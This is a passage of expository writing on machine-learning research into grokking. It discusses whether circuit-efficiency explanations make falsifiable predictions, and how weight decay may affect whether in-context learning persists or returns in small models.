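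Jeffares and van der Schaar use a deliberately absurd example to show how easily such an explanation can fit the data. They round a network's weights, count how many are prime numbers, and find that the count tracks test performance in examples of both grokking and double descent. That correlation is no reason to conclude that prime weights help a network generalize. They therefore want theories that make falsifiable predictions outside the setting for which researchers designed them. They still want researchers to study grokking, and they credit that work with useful by-products, such as the discovery by Prieto's team of rounding errors in the softmax.

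The efficiency account does well on part of this standard. Varma's team used it to predict ungrokking before observing it, while a count of prime weights gives no reason to expect ungrokking. Some of the team's numerical predictions failed, so the theory is not flexible enough to fit every possible result.

The circuit efficiency explanation is less certain beyond arithmetic. Wang's team used it to explain why the ratio of facts matters, but replaced weight norm with a count of facts. Varma's team applied it to in-context learning only as a hypothesis about results from Aaditya Singh's team. Singh's team also provides the best reply to Jeffares and van der Schaar. It tried weight penalties because of their role in grokking, and found a way to preserve in-context learning, which people value in language models. The team warns that small models trained for a very long time could lose this ability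 without their developers noticing, because the training loss keeps falling. It did not test this in large language models, and it expected the variety and uneven word frequencies of natural text to delay the ability's disappearance.

A more demanding test would start with a network in which in-context learning has already faded and then turn on moderate weight decay. In *Strategy Coopetition*, in-context learning did not emerge once the late strategy had fully formed, but no weight decay was reported for those runs. If in-context learning is the more efficient strategy and training can still find it, weight decay should bring it back without any change to the data.
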